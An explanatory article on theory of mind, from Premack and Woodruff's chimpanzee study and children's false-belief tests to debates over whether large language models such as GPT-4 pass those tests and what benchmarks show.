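# Theory of mind in large language models

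## What is theory of mind, and how do psychologists test for it?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to others, and to use them to predict behaviour. For example, someone who sees a friend patting her pockets at the front door might conclude that she wants her keys and thinks she has them on her. Psychologists call this "mentalizing". The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Developmental psychologists took up the idea in the 1980s and built a small set of tests, mostly short stories acted out with dolls, to find out when children begin to understand that other people can be wrong. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave versions of the same tests to large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Much of the debate since then depends on what the tests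 measure in people.

### Sarah and the videotapes

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a study of chimpanzees, defining it as the ability to impute mental states to oneself and to others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe beliefs directly, but an individual can infer them and use them to predict what another creature will do. The study asked only whether a chimpanzee imputes mental states at all, and left for later how well it does so. It also left out embedded cases such as "Mary knows that John thinks he will win", which psychologists now call higher-order theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff remarked that even humans grow uncomfortable after about four levels of embedding.

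The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had ten years of cognitive testing behind her and had watched a lot of commercial television. She watched four thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach some bananas. Each tape showed a different problem: the bananas hung too high, lay too far outside the bars, lay outside behind a box, or lay outside behind a box full of cement blocks. The trainer paused the tape on its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution (such as the man stepping onto a box), and left the room to avoid giving her hints. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the cement-block problem. In a second series, the problems did not involve food. An actor rattled a locked cage, or shivered next to a heater that was not working. Sarah matched the key to the cage and the burning wick to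 the heater without a mistake. When she had to choose between an intact, a twisted and a broken key, or between an unlit, a lit and a burnt-out wick, she made one error in twelve trials.

Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah saw a man who wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They also seriously considered that she might have been completing a familiar sequence of events from her own life, or that she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do there. To test the second explanation, which they called empathy, they filmed the banana problems again with two actors, Sarah's favourite trainer and a man she showed no affection for, and offered her photographs of success and of mishap. She chose success for the favourite in all eight trials, but for the other man in only two of eight. If she had merely imagined herself in the cage, she should have treated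 the two alike. They also tested whether she expected a small child to know less than an adult, but the result was uninformative because she picked the correct solution for both, on ten trials out of twelve.

So the experiments had shown nothing about knowledge that differs from one person to another, as three philosophers, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, independently noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) reconstructs their reasoning. If Sarah and the actor both know where the food is, Sarah can predict what he will do from her own knowledge, without thinking about his mind. Her knowledge and his beliefs lead to different predictions only when he believes something she knows to be false. Dennett proposed a test: a chimpanzee sees an experimenter leave the key to a banana locker in box A, then sees a second person secretly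 move the key to box B. If the chimpanzee attributes beliefs, it should expect the experimenter to go to box A. Bennett's *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition* (1978) suggested a similar test and raised another difficulty, which has never been fully resolved. Nobody could be sure whether Sarah took her task to be predicting what the man would do or picking the picture she liked.

### Three tests of false belief

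In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner of the University of Salzburg turned the philosophers' suggestion into a test for children, who can point to where they expect someone to look, something a chimpanzee can't easily communicate. In their best-known story, which PsyBlog retells, a boy called Maxi sees his mother put chocolate into a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, she uses some of it for a cake and puts the rest into a green cupboard. The child is asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. A child who follows Maxi's belief points to the blue cupboard, and a child who goes by the facts points to the green one. This is an unexpected-transfer task, one kind of false-belief task. In false-belief tasks, one must predict what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do.

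Wimmer and Perner told children two stories of this sort. None of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to where the character would search in both stories, compared with 57% of the four-to-six-year-olds and 86% of the six-to-nine-year-olds, according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of psychological adaptations. Poor memory explains little of this, since the four-to-six-year-olds had forgotten the object's original location in only about a fifth of their errors. In the next part of the stories, the character wanted either to mislead a rival or to help a friend. Children who had understood where he would search also said, in 85% of cases, that he would send the rival to the place where the object really was and the friend to the empty one.

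Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, cut the story down to two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves it to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. Three more questions surround this one:

- The naming question (which doll is which?) rules out a child who has mixed up the characters.
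- The reality question (where is the marble really?) rules out a child who missed the move.
- The memory question (where was it in the beginning?) rules out a child who has forgotten the first location.

On a second trial, the marble went into the experimenter's pocket. This third location distinguishes a child who points to where the marble really is from one who always points to the same place or likes to be contrary. The study tested 27 typically developing children with a mean age of four years and five months, 14 children with Down's syndrome who averaged about eleven years old, and 20 autistic children who averaged about twelve. Every child answered every control question correctly. On the belief question, 23 of the 27 typically developing children (85%) and 12 of the 14 with Down's syndrome (86%) passed both trials, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children did. The other 16 autistic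 children pointed to where the marble really was both times.

The third test, the unexpected-contents task, uses no story. Instead, the child sees a container that holds something other than its appearance suggests. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987) introduced the task in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, using a tube of Smarties, the British chocolate sweets. Barreau and Morton (1999) describe the usual procedure in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*. The experimenter shows the child the tube and asks what is in it, and the child says "Smarties". The experimenter opens the tube to reveal pencils, puts them back, closes the lid, and asks what the child had first thought was inside. About 70% of three-year-olds answer "pencils", less than ten seconds after saying "Smarties". In another version, the experimenter asks what a friend who has not looked inside will think is in the tube.

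Perner, Leekam and Wimmer used the task to challenge three simple explanations of why young children fail: that they forget the facts, do not know what people normally expect, or misread the question. Younger three-year-olds still failed when they remembered the facts, and when the experimenters spelled out the expectation and reworded the question. The researchers concluded that these children cannot yet treat the same proposition as true for one person and false for another. Such a child is like a theatregoer who expects Romeo to live because Juliet is not really dead, a comparison from The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*.

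A child can pass this test without any notion of what Maxi believes. The child may reason that Maxi did not see the move, so he does not know, so he will look in the wrong place. With two cupboards, the wrong place can only be the empty one, so the child answers correctly. Researchers at Arizona State University therefore added a third hiding place, so that this reasoning no longer leads to a single answer. Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021) reports that children then did not succeed reliably until six or seven, which is two or three years later than the textbook age of four.

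Another check is the true-belief control, a near-identical story in which the character watches the object being moved and so is not mistaken. According to Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), researchers first used it to show that three-year-olds can follow the story and the question. Three-year-olds typically pass this version and fail the false-belief one. Oddly, many older children do the reverse. Sceptics take this as a sign that the older children never understood belief. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür suspect that the question throws them instead, because it is strange for an adult to ask where a character will look for something the character has just seen being put away.

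### Infants

Children were thought to be unable to pass false-belief tests until age four, so it was a surprise when Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds seemed to expect people to act on false beliefs. Their method needs no words because it relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events they do not expect. The infants watched an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes, then saw the toy move to the other box while she could not see it. They looked longer when she reached into the box that held the toy than when she reached into the one where she had left it. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and colleagues found that two-year-olds looked at the place where a mistaken person would search before the person reached for it.

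Perner and Ted Ruffman soon objected that infants might have learned a rule about behaviour, that people look for things where they last saw them, without understanding belief. Sceptics about animal minds raise the same objection to experiments with apes. Replication has been a worse problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists failures by several groups between 2018 and 2021, including a two-laboratory attempt to repeat the Southgate study exactly. When the ManyBabies consortium, a network of infant laboratories, drew up a shared protocol, its members started with something simpler than false belief: whether toddlers' glances distinguish a person who knows where something is from one who does not. The infant evidence is too weak to show that babies understand beliefs, but a null result from eye movements does not show that they lack this understanding.

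### Theory or simulation?

The tests show roughly when children succeed, but not how they do it. According to the theory-theory, which Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman did much to develop, people apply a learned theory of minds. It consists of generalisations, such as that seeing leads to knowing, which children revise as they encounter new evidence. According to simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman defended from the 1980s, people use their own mind as a model. They imagine being in the other person's situation and see how their own mind responds, which is close to what Premack and Woodruff had called empathy.

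The Smarties test became evidence in this dispute. Gopnik pointed out that three-year-olds do about as badly when asked about their own earlier belief as when asked about somebody else's, which is odd if we know our own minds directly and other minds by extension. Simulation theorists can reply that children typically answer with what they themselves know because they fail to set that knowledge aside when simulating. Premack and Woodruff had already noticed that the two views are hard to separate, because imagining being a three-year-old requires first knowing what a three-year-old knows, which looks like theory. Many psychologists now accept some mixture of the two.

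The two accounts have different implications for a system trained only on text. If theory of mind is a learned theory, text is a promising source for it, because writers constantly explain what people did by what those people wanted and believed. If it depends on using one's own perception and decision-making to model other people's, a system without human-like perceptions or wants would have little to use as a model, and we would expect it to do well on familiar kinds of story and badly on others.

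### The dispute over autism

Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group fail to employ a theory of mind, and that general learning difficulties are not the reason. Baron-Cohen later called this failure "mindblindness", the title of his 1995 book. The 1985 experiment supports the conclusion about learning difficulties, because the autistic children had a higher average verbal mental age (five years five months) than the children with Down's syndrome (two years eleven months) and still did far worse.

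The inference from there to a missing faculty is much weaker. Four of the twenty autistic children passed both trials, so failure on this task cannot be what autism consists in. Francesca Happé found in 1995 that autistic children with greater verbal ability were more likely to pass, though they needed a verbal mental age of about nine for an even chance, compared with about four for other children. Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau argued in a 2019 review that key findings had failed to replicate, that results from different tests of theory of mind hardly agree, and that scores predict little about social life. Dennett, who thought of the test after watching a puppet show, disliked the form it took. He recalls in *An Intellectualist Fossil*, an episode of the podcast Neurodiving, that he wanted researchers to look for spontaneous behaviour such as laughter, because answers to verbal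 questions are too hard to interpret.

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, proposed a different account in 2012, the "double empathy problem". Milton argued that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, both sides have trouble reading people whose experience is unlike their own. Psychologists had tested only the autistic side. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 by having chains of eight adults pass on a story. All-autistic chains preserved as much of the story as all-non-autistic ones, and mixed chains lost more. That study had only nine chains, and a much larger one by the same group in 2025 found no difference between the three kinds. The newer result weakens the evidence for Milton's claim about mixed groups, but it doesn't support the mindblindness account either.

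### What a failure shows

Bloom and German (2000) point out that the Sally-Anne task requires more than an understanding of belief. The child also has to follow two characters through a story, work out that Sally could not have seen the object being moved, and remember both where it was and where it is now. A child could fail the task because of trouble with any of these.

Small changes to the procedure can greatly change the scores. In experiments that Barreau and Morton describe, children "posted" a picture of Smarties into a box just after saying what they thought was in the tube. Later, 86% of them correctly recalled their mistaken belief, compared with about 30% normally. When children posted real Smarties instead, only 44% recalled it, and some insisted that they had expected pencils. Barreau and Morton think the ordinary procedure makes children overwrite their first belief before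 storing it, in which case failure would reflect a limit of memory and give no evidence about their concept of belief. Paula Rubio-Fernández and Bart Geurts found that 80% of three-year-olds passed a false-belief task streamlined with Duplo toys, while 22.7% passed the Smarties task, according to Medical Xpress' *How to pass the false-belief task before your fourth birthday* (2012). Researchers who later compared Duplo and standard versions found no sign of earlier understanding, so guessing may partly explain the Duplo result.

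A subject can fail a false-belief task and still have a theory of mind. To conclude that the subject lacks one, an experimenter has to show that it could follow the story, remember the facts and understand the question as intended. The reality and memory questions check whether the subject knows the facts, but they do much less to check whether it understood the test question, which was Bennett's worry about Sarah.

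## Did theory of mind emerge in language models?

Before 2023, tests of large language models gave little sign of theory of mind. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3, then one of the largest models, on two sets of questions. The first set, SocialIQa, describes everyday situations and asks about people's motives and reactions, with three answers to choose from. GPT-3 got 55% right, more than 30 points below the human score, and often mixed up the people involved. In one story, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children. Asked what Tracy would want to do next, GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which is more likely to be Aubrey's plan. The second set, ToMi, consists of computer-generated stories like the Sally-Anne test. GPT-3 correctly answered at least 90% of the questions about where the object was or had been. On questions about where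 someone would look for it or think it was, GPT-3 scored at most 60%, when guessing would have scored 50%.

Sap and colleagues suspected the training text caused the models' poor performance. Writers leave out what their readers already know and tend to follow one main character at a time, so the text contains little about what the other characters can see or want. The researchers doubted that larger models alone would fix this.

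Kosinski's preprint *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (February 2023) drew the opposite conclusion about text. Characters in stories often believe different things, and a model predicts the next word better if it tracks who believes what, so training could produce this ability without anyone designing it. Kosinski pointed out that children's theory of mind also correlates with their language ability, and that people with very little exposure to language develop theory of mind late. This argument is only a weak reason to expect belief-tracking, because training rewards any shortcut that predicts the words equally well.

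### Forty tasks, sixteen prompts each

In the preprint, GPT-3-davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 90% of 40 false-belief tasks. But every story was about someone who was mistaken, so a model could pass by always answering "mistaken". Kosinski revised the study after reviewers raised problems, and the journal PNAS published it in October 2024 as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*.

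The final version has 20 unexpected-contents tasks and 20 unexpected-transfer tasks. Each task has eight stories: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and the same four with the two objects or places swapped. In the contents controls, the character looks inside the container, the label is correct, or someone the character believes says what is inside. In the transfer controls, the character watches the move, the character hears about it, or the object goes back to where it was. After each story, the model completes two sentences, one about the facts and one about what the character believes or will do. It must complete all 16 correctly to solve the task.

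Davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski corrected the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. It solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. Kosinski compares this to the performance of six-year-olds, using averages from 178 earlier studies, but the comparison is loose because those studies usually scored children less strictly.

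Kosinski treats the small drop as a sign that GPT-4's answers are robust, and the large one as a sign that older models relied on something simpler. But part of the large drop comes from the number of prompts per task, which rose from four to sixteen when the controls were added. If a model's mistakes fell at random and it got all four right 60% of the time, it would get all sixteen right only about 13% of the time. So davinci-003's fall to 20% doesn't show that it always answered "mistaken". Checking that requires looking at which stories it got wrong.

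### The popcorn bag

In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, but she reads the label. In the preprint, the model correctly completed a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag with "chocolate" 99% of the time, and correctly completed a sentence about what she finds when she opens it with "popcorn" 100% of the time.

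In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made four small changes to this story and four to a transfer story, in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is at school. Each change alters the answer that a person following the character's beliefs would give. The same model, which Ullman calls GPT-3.5, got all eight wrong.

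| Story | Ullman's change | GPT-3.5's answer about the belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| Cat | The containers are transparent | Where John left it | 94% |
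| Cat | The cat is *on* the containers, and John looks around | Where John left it | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Where John left it | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Where John left it | 99% |

The case in which Sam cannot read is the least clear test of these, since she has no reason to expect either food and the sentence forces a choice between them. The error in the last case is hard to excuse, because Mark put the cat in the box himself and GPT-3.5 still answered that he thinks it is in the basket.

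Ullman also corrected one of his own results. Each popcorn story had a second sentence to complete, about what Sam is delighted to have found and loves eating. He first reported that GPT-3.5 got this wrong for the transparent bag too, but a stray double space in his prompt had flipped the answer to "chocolate". Without it, the model favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. The correction removes one failure, but it also shows that a trivial change to the prompt could change the model's answer.

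Ullman thinks eight failures should count for more than dozens of successes, and compares the model to a machine that supposedly multiplies. If the machine got a hundred easy products right but failed completely on 213 × 261, people would suspect it had memorised the easy ones rather than say it had learned multiplication with 99% success.

### Kosinski's replies

Kosinski replied in the revised paper that Ullman had picked only two of the 40 tasks, which shows that failures exist but not how common they are. He added that no number of failures can prove that a model lacks theory of mind, just as seeing many white swans does not prove that there are no black ones. A model might also fail for an irrelevant reason. Poor children once failed an intelligence-test item because they didn't know what a regatta was, and davinci-003 might not have understood the word "transparent".

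Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) had by then tested Ullman's changes more widely in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applying them across Kosinski's stories to make 183 questions. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original transfer stories and 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent and 0% when "in" became "on". An older model, davinci-002, had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two. The newer model was therefore better at the classic story but worse at these two variants, as one would expect if it had learned the classic pattern too well. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may add to the problem, because a helpful model treats every detail in the question as relevant, including a useless label.

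These results answer the complaint about sampling. The point about swans is correct but does not help Kosinski much, because a sceptic only has to show that the evidence for theory of mind is weak. Ullman argues that scepticism should be the starting point, since people readily see minds in things that have none.

The objection about the word "transparent" is easier to test. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues took 14 contents stories with a transparent container, such as one labeled "jam" that holds ice cream, and reworded them one step at a time. They gave each version to the models 20 times. GPT-4 got about 20% right on the original wording, and its score stayed at 20% when they wrote "see-through" instead and when they added that anyone could see inside. It rose to 40% when they added that the character looks at the container after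 reading the label, and to 90% when they added that she looks "and recognizes what is inside".

They then checked whether any similar sentence would have helped. Adding that she recognizes what is written on the label brought GPT-4 to only 27%, and adding that she visualizes what is inside brought it to 56%. So most of the improvement came from mentioning that she recognizes the contents.

This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 failed because it couldn't interpret the word. It didn't infer that a person who looks at something will know what it is. Kosinski could say that this is a gap in common sense, separate from theory of mind. Pi and colleagues disagree, and I think they are right in substance, because the idea that seeing leads to knowing is one of the first things a theory of mind has to contain.

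The 90% also calls for caution, because the reworded story nearly gives the answer away. It states what the character knows, which the model is supposed to work out using theory of mind. Still, the new wording is no closer to Kosinski's originals than the old wording was, so GPT-4 cannot have improved just by matching a familiar story. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less reliable than human reasoning. They also note that people did relatively poorly on the transparent container in a study by Strachan and colleagues, so failing this one variation doesn't show much on its own.

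### Had the models seen the answers?

A model might also pass because its training data contained the test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included part of a large benchmark collection that contains SocialIQa questions. When Sap and colleagues added newer models to their study in March 2023, GPT-4 scored 79% on SocialIQa but only 59% on ToMi's questions about beliefs. They declined to draw conclusions from the higher score.

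Kosinski took precautions against the models having memorised the tests. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models were trained on data from before September 2021. A model that had memorised the Smarties test would also have to adapt the answer to the controls and the swapped versions. Kosinski accepts that the models had read many similar stories. In his view, they would acquire theory of mind from such stories, and children also learn from stories about people who disagree.

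Shapira and colleagues argue that nobody can show that theory of mind emerged spontaneously in language models without knowing what was in their training data, which OpenAI keeps secret. The models could have trained on related datasets, descriptions of the psychological tests, or conversations with users who were trying out the tests.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) went further in a letter to PNAS, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, suggesting that developers had probably trained or engineered newer models to solve these tasks. They predicted that such a model would attribute false beliefs where there are none, for instance when the container is transparent. GPT-4 had already made that mistake in 2023, but this is weak evidence of deliberate training, because the model could have learned the pattern from the many textbooks and articles that contain the Sally-Anne story.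 More usefully, Pang and colleagues also proposed testing models on problems whose whole structure differs from that of the published tasks, instead of changing the names and objects. Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, do much better on Ullman's variations. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories for these variations because newer models could have been trained on the originals. They tested GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with and without reasoning.

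Claude got full marks with reasoning on and 70% with reasoning off on the ten questions about the four contents variations and the phone call. In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes a label on it himself, then reads the words "nike shoes". Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, saying the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer.

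The models did much worse on the other two transfer variations. When the containers were transparent, GPT-5 got half marks and every other model got zero. When "on" replaced "in", every model got zero. De Haan and colleagues think the models struggle because these stories require picturing the scene.

The stories may be a simpler explanation. Each variation has only one story, with two questions. In the "on" story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu comes back into the room, and the story ends by stating that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. In Ullman's version John looks around the room, but this story never mentions that Adu does. A reader could reasonably answer that Adu will look on the chest, at least for the moment when he walks in. The transparent story leaves out the same detail. The reasoning models mostly got the see-through shoe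 box story right, and in that story the character reads the label, so he must be looking at the box. The scores of zero are therefore weak evidence about whether these models understand that seeing leads to knowing.

Scores from a larger benchmark, a reworded version of ToMi, are more troubling. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, got 99.5% and 28.5% at its highest setting. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did better on true-belief questions (80.5%) than on false-belief ones (38.5%). If we looked only at false beliefs, the reasoning models would seem to have mastered the test, but they often attributed false beliefs to people whose beliefs were true. As with older children,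 the oddness of the question may be partly to blame.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already sometimes reach, but doesn't give them a new ability. On this view, Ullman's variations showed that GPT-3.5 was unreliable, not that it lacked theory of mind. The Claude comparison fits this view, but it involves few questions, and Claude with reasoning switched off differs from a model that was never trained to reason. Newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies, so the older models' failures are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

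### Kosinski's dilemma

The preprint ended by arguing that if language models pass the standard tests, either they have theory of mind, or the tests do not measure it and psychologists should reconsider decades of work with children. Kosinski favoured the first option there, but the published version is more cautious and leaves the choice to the reader.

Kosinski's paper does, however, defend the possibility against an argument by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following written instructions. From outside, the person seems to understand Chinese, but they don't, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand either. Kosinski replies by imagining a Chinese speaker's brain in which every neuron is replaced by a tiny room of this kind that does exactly what the neuron did.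 None of the rooms' operators would know Chinese, but he thinks the whole brain still would. A language model's network lies somewhere between a single neuron and that brain. This is a good reply to the claim that a network cannot understand because its parts don't, but it gives no reason to think that a network begins to understand when it starts to pass false-belief tasks.

Ullman's first answer to the dilemma was that it did not yet arise, because the models of early 2023 failed the tests once he changed them slightly. He did not expect this answer to last, since later models might well pass his variations too. His second answer was that a test can be valid for children and not for machines. When we judge whether someone has a mind, we consider how they produce their behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. We can ignore a recorded message that tells us to have a nice day, but it would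 be rude to ignore a person who says the same thing. Children hear or read far less language than a model trains on, and we have reason to think that children and models are built differently. A four-year-old who passes the Sally-Anne test is unlikely to have learned how from thousands of versions of it.

This seems right about the dilemma, because what a test result means depends on how else the subject could have passed. But it also means that Ullman could still doubt that a model had theory of mind even if it passed every variation anyone could devise. He had also declined to publish a systematic set of variations, saying that developers could train models on it. Two years later, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) described the evidence as mixed and observed that more tests had not brought agreement. If the dispute is about how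 models reach their answers, some of the evidence has to come from studying their internal workings.

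## Do wider tests and the models' internals show that they track beliefs?

False-belief stories test only a small part of how people reason about other people's minds. People also take hints, recognise sarcasm and notice tactless remarks. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested these abilities alongside false belief. They gave five tests to 250 people, about 50 per test, and to the models GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B. Each model took each test 15 times in separate chats.

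People and models all scored close to perfect on false-belief tests. GPT-4 scored higher than people at recognising irony, at working out what a speaker was hinting at, and at explaining why characters in "strange stories" say things they don't mean. It scored lower than people only on faux pas. LLaMA2-70B was the weakest model overall, but it scored higher than people on faux pas, with a perfect score in all but one run.

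### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer to this type of question is "no" in every story. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but usually answered that the story doesn't make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of the GPT models' 349 answers were that the speaker did know.

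GPT-4's answer is defensible. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee had the same intuition as GPT-4 about another story, on which people averaged only 78%. To find out why GPT-4 gave such answers, Strachan and colleagues also asked it whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every answer right. It could work out the most likely explanation but would not commit to one when asked directly.

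A model that always answers "didn't know" would also pass the reworded test. To rule this out, the researchers wrote six new stories in three versions each: one suggests that the speaker didn't know, one suggests that she did, and one gives no hint. They gave these to the models and to 900 more people. Both hints moved GPT-4's answers in the right direction, as they did people's. LLaMA2-70B answered much the same whether the story implied that the speaker knew or gave no hint, and it said every time that someone had made an offensive remark. Its high score on the original test came largely from a bias that happened to match the answer key.

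Another referee objected that the study's new false-belief stories kept the old plot, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. In the referee's version, Beth only thinks about taking out Anna's concert tickets while Anna is in the bathroom. She moves them after Anna comes back. GPT-4 still answered that Anna would look in the old pocket. When Strachan and colleagues added altered stories like Ullman's, the GPT models did badly, but 757 people also failed on half of the alterations. Hu and colleagues point out that the models still did significantly worse than people.

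### Beliefs about beliefs

Higher-order theory of mind may be a harder test, since even adults lose track of who thinks what about whom. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters. Each story comes with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten of matching length about plain facts, which check whether the reader can follow long sentences. The researchers count the reader's own belief as the first order, so the Sally-Anne test is second-order and their hardest statements are sixth-order.

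They collected 29,259 answers from people in the UK, each of whom saw one statement. They also tested five models: LaMDA, PaLM, Flan-PaLM, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and GPT-4. LaMDA answered "true" to everything, and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. The best two models came close to people:

| Order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
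| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

Street and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 exceeds adults at the sixth order, but the difference was not significant in their statistical test. Each order has only 14 statements, and the researchers gave each one to the models in four slightly different ways, so the gap is six answers out of 56. GPT-4 and people differed significantly only at the fifth order, where people did better. The human scores show how often the majority answered correctly, and a majority usually does better than a typical individual.

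When Street and colleagues tested GPT-4 in January 2024, it handled nested beliefs about as well as a group of adults, at least when it only had to judge a statement true or false. Nobody appears to have published scores for newer models on these stories.

### Benchmarks and their flaws

Most new benchmarks try to fix a flaw in an earlier one. ToMi (2019) uses computer-generated stories that follow templates, so a model can do well by learning the templates. FANToM (2023) instead uses conversations that some of the speakers partly miss. According to Hu and colleagues, models did poorly on it, even after extra training or when told to reason step by step.

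A model might also state a character's belief correctly but ignore it when predicting what the character will do. SimpleToM (2024) addresses this problem, and the same gap shows up on BigToM, a 2023 benchmark. In one BigToM story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The model has to choose between two answers about what Noor believes is in the pitcher or what she will do next.

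*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) reports scores for several models on BigToM. When the character had missed the change, GPT-4 got 98% right on beliefs and 81% on actions. Claude-2 got 75% on beliefs and 36% on actions, and GPT-3.5 got 69% and 19%. Guessing would score 50%, so on the action questions the two weaker models usually predicted what someone who knew about the change would do.

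Perspective-taking prompts have the model first cut the story down to what the character knows, then answer the question from the shortened story. If Noor's version leaves out the swap, the question about her belief becomes an ordinary question about what is in the pitcher. Hu and colleagues list this among the methods that raise models' scores. The improvement suggests that some failures come from not separating the character's knowledge from the reader's, much as simulation theorists say of three-year-olds. But the person who wrote the prompt supplied the idea of separating them, so a higher score is weaker evidence of what the model does unprompted.

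Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, argue that most benchmarks remain too close to the false-belief task. Their benchmark has 8,513 questions in Chinese and English covering 46 kinds of task, from white lies to working out what someone else can see. Of the 22 models they tested, the best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. Older kinds of task were close to saturated, with the average score across all the models near 90–100% on most questions.

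Surprisingly, GPT-5.1 got 96% on stories about people hiding their emotions, which children learn to understand late, but only 62% on the See-Know task, which tests whether someone who hasn't perceived something can know about it. Models also struggled with this idea in Ullman's transparent-container tests. On questions about what another person perceives, the median accuracy was about 20%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

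The perception result is less general than it looks because it rests on only two of the 46 tasks. One of them requires picturing a scene from another angle, and Tong and colleagues made its 300 questions by swapping new nouns into five examples. They also told the models to answer every task without reasoning, so the overall scores may understate what the models can do. GPT-5.1's score may instead be too high, because it drafted most of the questions and answers, although people checked them.

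### What would count as having theory of mind?

A high score doesn't show that a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is named after. Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two different standards. One is whether a model infers the same mental state as a person who sees the same action, and the other is whether it does so by the same process. Most favourable studies test the first and most critical ones look for the second, so both can be right.

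Hu and colleagues care more about the second. They imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows that it recognises itself by touching a red dot on its forehead after seeing the dot in a mirror. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the test, but we wouldn't conclude that it recognises itself.

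A problem with this standard is that nobody knows what *f* is in people, as the dispute between theory-theory and simulation theory shows. Street and colleagues also argue that a process unlike ours should count if it is general and robust enough. The robot would fail this looser standard too, since it would touch its forehead on seeing a red dot on a wall. So we can reject the robot without requiring that a machine think as we do.

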